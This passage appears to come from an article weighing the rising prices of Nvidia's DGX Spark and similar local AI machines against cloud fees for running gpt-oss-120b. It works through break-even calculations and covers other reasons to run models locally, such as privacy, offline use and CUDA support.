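The DGX Spark launched at $3,999, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia DGX Spark now available for $3,999* (2025). In its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, Nvidia attributed the first increase to worldwide constraints in memory supply and said the hardware hadn't changed. Other stores took longer to raise their prices, and buyers could still find a DGX Spark for close to $3,999 as late as September, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026).

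On October 2, Nvidia raised the DGX Spark's price to $6,995, 75% above the launch price. Funk attributes the price pressure to soaring demand for main memory and the flash memory in SSDs. The DGX Spark is especially exposed to that pressure because its main selling point is its 128 GB of memory.

On the same day, Nvidia introduced a 64 GB version, which only partner companies sell, starting at $4,999. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) calls it "otherwise identical", and it keeps the ConnectX-7. But it costs $1,000 more than the full version did a year earlier, and gpt-oss-120b no longer fits. Two linked together have 128 GB and can run such a model faster than one 128 GB DGX Spark, but the pair costs $9,998, which is 43% more.

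Dell's prices rose even faster. In January 2026, Dell sold its GB10 machine with 128 GB and a 2 TB SSD for $4,139.34. By late November, the price had almost doubled to $7,901. Between those dates, Clark (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup* that Dell's machine was $1,000 cheaper than the DGX Spark, which was hard to find. A buyer should therefore check current prices rather than rely on a review from a few months earlier.

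### When does a local machine pay for itself?

Many people justify buying a local machine by the cloud fees it saves. Those savings are easy to check for gpt-oss-120b, because hosting companies offer the same model.

StorageReview measured about 38 tokens per second for this model on Dell's GB10 machine when it mainly wrote text. Other tests reached 41 to 58, so 40 is a reasonable, slightly cautious figure. A machine that writes at this speed without a break produces:

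**40 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = 3.46 million tokens per day**

In 2025, hosting companies commonly charged about $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. At those rates, a full day's output is worth $2.07. Cloud prices for a given open model tend to fall over time, so using 2025 prices favors the local machine.

Electricity reduces the saving. The GPU in Dell's machine drew 40 to 45 watts while generating text. If the whole computer draws 100 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs $0.17, a day's electricity costs $0.41, which leaves a daily saving of $1.66. Microsoft's $5,999.99 machine would then pay for itself after almost ten years of generating text day and night. At 58 tokens per second, it would take a little over six years.

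Most owners would use it far less than that. The next table uses the same prices and electricity costs for other patterns of use, with speeds from earlier DGX Spark tests.

| Use | Tokens per day | Cloud price per day | Time to pay off $5,999.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes for 2 hours a day | 0.29 million written | $0.17 | over 100 years |
| Writes all day, one request at a time | 3.5 million written | $2.07 | 10 years |
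| Writes all day, 32 requests at once | 19 million written | $11.61 | 18 months |
| Reads 20,000 new tokens for every 500 it writes, all day | 83 million read, 2.1 million written | $13.77 | 15 months |

The last row shows that the N1X design has an economic advantage in reading tokens. Cloud companies charge about a quarter as much for reading a token as for writing one, but the GB10 reads tokens about 60 times as fast as it writes them. A day of reading therefore replaces much more cloud spending than a day of writing. A company searching or classifying a huge archive could recover the cost in a little over a year.

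Few individuals have 83 million tokens of new text to process each day. Coding agents send enormous amounts of input, but most of it repeats the same conversation, and cloud companies often charge less for repeated text. When the machine handles one request at a time, electricity alone costs about $0.12 per million tokens written. If a hosting company charges less than that, the cloud is cheaper even for someone who got the computer for free.

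If a local model replaces a stronger one that costs $10 per million output tokens, a full day's output would be worth about $35, and the machine would pay for itself in six months. This comparison is fair only for tasks that the weaker model does well enough. For those tasks, the buyer could also save most of the money by switching to gpt-oss-120b in the cloud, without buying a machine.

A computer also has other uses, so someone who needs a good laptop or desktop anyway can count only the extra cost of the N1X machine. They can also sell it later. The memory shortage has helped people who bought a DGX Spark in October 2025, since its list price is now $3,000 higher than what they paid, but later buyers can't rely on a similar rise.

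### Reasons other than cost

For most people, saving money is a poor reason to run models locally, and privacy is a better one. A lawyer, doctor or company may have documents that no outside company may see, whatever its terms of service. In November 2026, Nvidia advertised that local processing keeps code and files on the PC. This doesn't apply to work that an agent sends to the cloud. The agent software Hermes, for example, can send harder tasks there through Nvidia's routing program Switchyard.

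A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship, at a remote research site or in a laboratory that keeps its computers offline for security. And it stays the same for as long as the owner keeps the file. Cloud companies change and retire models, which is a nuisance for researchers who want to repeat an experiment and for businesses that have tested a process with one version. A Strix Halo machine offers both benefits too, and costs less than an N1X machine.

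CUDA is the main reason to choose Nvidia. Most AI research code is written for Nvidia GPUs, and developers can run much of it on an N1X through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, including tools for training a model further on their own data. This may save someone who learns or develops AI software many hours, which could easily be worth the $2,350 price difference from AMD, but someone who only wants to chat with a model gains little from it. Geerling (2025), in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, made the same distinction about the GB10. Even before prices rose, he considered its price "not great" for people who just want to run language models on a small desktop.

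The strongest argument for the cloud is model quality, because the best models are available only there and many of the best open ones are too large for 128 GB. The difference in quality matters most for long tasks that an agent completes alone, where a small early mistake can ruin the later steps. It hardly matters for sorting email, extracting data from invoices or summarizing a report. A local machine therefore suits people with a lot of simple, private work better than people with a few very difficult problems.

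Hosting companies offer the same open models, so a buyer can find out which group they belong to by trying gpt-oss-120b on typical tasks, using documents that aren't confidential. If the answers aren't good enough there, they won't be any better on an N1X. Ten million output tokens cost about $6 at the rate above, a thousandth of the price of the machine.
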